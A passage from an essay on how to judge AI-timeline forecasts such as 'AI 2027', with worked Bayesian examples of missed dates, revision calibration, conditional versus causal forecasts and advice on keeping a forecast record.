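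Habryka's argument is a good reason for forecasters to publish a date they believe in. It is a weaker defence of the title "AI 2027", because Kokotajlo and Lifland both thought that AGI would probably arrive after 2027. A subtitle such as "our most likely year, though we expect it to take longer" would have let others correct the forecasters' actual view. It might also have attracted fewer readers than the original title, which drew almost a million people to the website in the first few weeks. It is unclear from research on false alarms how much credibility forecasters would lose if the year they named turned out to be wrong.

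### How much a passed date proves

Suppose the minister trusts two forecasters equally. The bolder one gives AI a 27% chance of matching top experts by the end of 2028, and the more cautious one gives it 10%. They therefore give a 73% and a 90% chance, respectively, that AI will not match top experts by then. If it doesn't, the odds between the forecasters move from 1:1 to 0.73:0.90, so the minister's confidence in the bolder one should fall only from 50% to about 45%.

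| Bolder forecast | More cautious forecast | Confidence in the bolder forecaster if the event has not happened | If it has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27% | 10% | 45% | 73% |
| 63% | 7% | 28% | 90% |
| 90% | 10% | 10% | 90% |

A missed date is strong evidence against a forecaster only if the forecaster was confident in it. The middle row compares Kokotajlo's March 2026 figure for January 2033 with the figure from someone who spreads the probability evenly over a hundred years. Even if seven years pass without such AI, the minister should not dismiss the bolder forecast altogether.

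The same calculation applies to *AI 2027*. Around the time of publication, Lifland gave AGI a 20–25% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. If it doesn't, that forecast should lose very little credibility. The November 2026 forecast, that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, is bolder. Suppose "probably" means 60%, a sceptic says 10%, and a reader thinks each is equally likely to be right. If no such researcher arrives in 2027, the reader's confidence in the forecasters should fall from 50% to about 31%. The public may still hold a miss against the first forecast more than the second, because the title *AI 2027* is much better known than the update.

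The November forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. The forecasters should say now what would count as a substantial slowdown. If they wait until 2028 to decide, critics will reasonably suspect them of looking for an excuse.

### Scoring a forecast before the event

If the minister doesn't want to wait until 2033 to find out whom to trust, she can ask both forecasters about smaller, earlier events, but only those on which they disagree will help her. If the bolder forecaster gives an 80% chance that AI companies' revenues will double this year and the cautious one gives 70%, a doubling shifts the odds toward the bolder one by only 8 to 7. If they give 60% and 10% for a large measured speedup in AI research, a speedup shifts the odds toward the bolder one by 6 to 1.

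The scenario's good record for August 2025 proved little, because the scenario describes fairly ordinary progress until early 2027, and many people who doubt the rest of the story expected that too. Lifland thinks useful evidence will appear before the predicted explosion, but that people will have to look for it carefully.

A forecaster's earlier work can also help readers judge a new forecast. In 2021 Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year forecast of AI. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, concludes that the forecast's technical predictions held up and that most of its political and cultural ones did not. For example, Kokotajlo correctly expected chatbots to develop into agents, but the rise in AI propaganda he expected did not happen. This record is a reason to trust him more about when AI will reach some level than about what governments will do.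 Nardo adds that politics and economics will increasingly determine how AI develops. If so, a good technical record will become a less reliable guide.

Readers can also check whether forecasters change their minds too much. A calibrated forecaster's next revision should be unpredictable, because anyone who knows that their estimate will rise next month should raise it today. If a calibrated forecaster starts at probability p and revises it until it reaches 0 or 1, the sum of the squared changes will average p × (1 − p) over many questions. For a forecast that starts at 50%, that is 0.25.

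Kokotajlo put the chance of AGI before 2028 at roughly 50% in January 2025, when his median was 2027. His estimate was between 10% and 27% in March 2026, and by November he and his colleagues gave figures from 35% to 65%. If his estimate went from 50% to 20% and back to 50%, the squared changes are 0.09 each, and the final move to 0 or 1 will add another 0.25. The total of 0.43 is well above 0.25, the average expected for a forecaster who starts at 50% and updates correctly. A forecaster with totals like that on many questions would be overreacting to news, but on a single question the news may have been surprising.

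A wider interval is not necessarily a bad sign either. The AI Futures Project said that another year of data should normally reduce the uncertainty about coding automation. But if progress turned out slower than expected, the remaining probability would spread over more distant years and the forecast could become less certain.

The minister also needs something to compare the adviser's scores with. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that specialised AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. Her officials could put the same short-term questions to one of these systems on the day the adviser publishes. If the adviser's Brier scores are no better than the system's after two years, the minister has little reason to prefer the adviser's judgement on questions of that kind.

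### When the warning may have worked

Suppose an adviser gives AI an 80% chance of taking over office work within ten years if governments do not ban the largest training runs, and a 20% chance if they do. Governments impose the ban, and ten years later people still do most office work. The outcome counts slightly in favour of the 20% forecast. It does not test the 80% forecast, which assumed no ban, so the adviser deserves neither praise nor blame for that one.

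The adviser may still want to claim that the warning prevented the change. To support that claim, the adviser needs evidence about what would have happened without the ban. Comparing the two forecasts may not provide it. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* distinguishes conditional forecasts from causal ones, which estimate what difference the condition makes.

The distinction matters because governments are more likely to ban training runs when AI is advancing quickly. Suppose AI is equally likely to be close or distant, and governments impose a ban in 80% of cases where it is close and 20% where it is distant.

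| Situation | Chance of a takeover of office work without a ban | With a ban |
|---|---|---|
| AI is close | 90% | 60% |
| AI is distant | 20% | 10% |
| Overall, in the cases where governments make that choice | 34% | 50% |

The ban reduces the chance that AI takes over in both situations. But AI is more likely to take over in the cases with a ban, because AI was already close in most of them. An official who saw only the bottom row might conclude that bans speed AI up. To avoid this, the adviser should estimate both outcomes from the same starting point, such as the AI systems that exist on the day of the decision.

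When forecasters say their warning worked, the minister can check whether they named the preventive action beforehand, whether it happened on the scale they said was necessary, and whether events had followed their forecast until then. If AI had already fallen years behind the predicted pace when the ban began, the ban would be a poor explanation for the missed date.

### Holding vague and undated forecasters to account

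Some forecasters name a date but leave the event vague. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but criticises it for being imprecise and not forecasting earlier milestones. The essay tries to define the event precisely enough to test, describes what would have to happen first, and concludes that the prediction is unlikely to come true. When critics define the event before the deadline, it is harder for anyone to loosen the definition afterwards.

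When a forecast has no date, readers have to infer one. In the argument over the title, a critic told Yudkowsky that he had not really been saying "I don't know". Yudkowsky had bet on 2030, suggested on social media that young children might not live to see kindergarten, and attacked forecasts of 2050 much more often than very early ones. The critic inferred a median between 2028 and 2030 from this. The critic added that these implied forecasts will have done worse than Cotra's published ones if AI able to destroy humanity arrives after 2037.

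It is fair to point out remarks that seem to hint at an early date, because the forecaster could otherwise take credit if the date proves right and deny having given one if it doesn't. But inferring a date from such remarks is uncertain. Yudkowsky objected to Cotra's method as well as her date, and someone can reject the reasoning behind "2050" without having another year in mind. An implied date should therefore count for less than a stated one.

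If a forecaster refuses to name a likely year, it is better to ask by what year they would be surprised if the event still hadn't happened, or for a minimum probability that it will happen in the next ten years. They may be willing to answer one of these questions. If they answer "2045", people can hold them to it. If they say that no delay would surprise them, they have made no claim about timing and should get no credit for foresight if the event comes early.

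### Keeping a record

The adviser can prevent many of these arguments by following a short procedure:

1. Record the exact definition of the event and the full distribution on the day of publication, including the mode, the median and any conditions. When a better definition comes along, forecast both for a while, so that readers can tell a new opinion from a new question.
2. Fix the review dates in advance, perhaps every six months, with a list of the measures to check. An adviser who reviews the forecast only after dramatic news will tend to overreact to it.
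3. Publish the reasons for every change, including how much of it comes from new evidence, from corrections to the method and from time passing. Lifland can no longer remember exactly why his median moved from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024, except that he had been spending time with people who expected AI sooner.
4. Report misses in the terms first used. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a forecaster recalls expecting AI's time horizon on easily checked programming tasks to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks. It turned out to be about 20 times as long, and he gives both figures and refers readers to the original prediction.

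If AI has not matched top experts by January 2029, the adviser's report to the minister might read:

"In 2026 I forecast a 27% chance that this would happen by the end of 2028. I have since moved my median from 2030 to 2034. Three of those four years are because it has not happened yet, and the fourth is because of slower growth in computing power."
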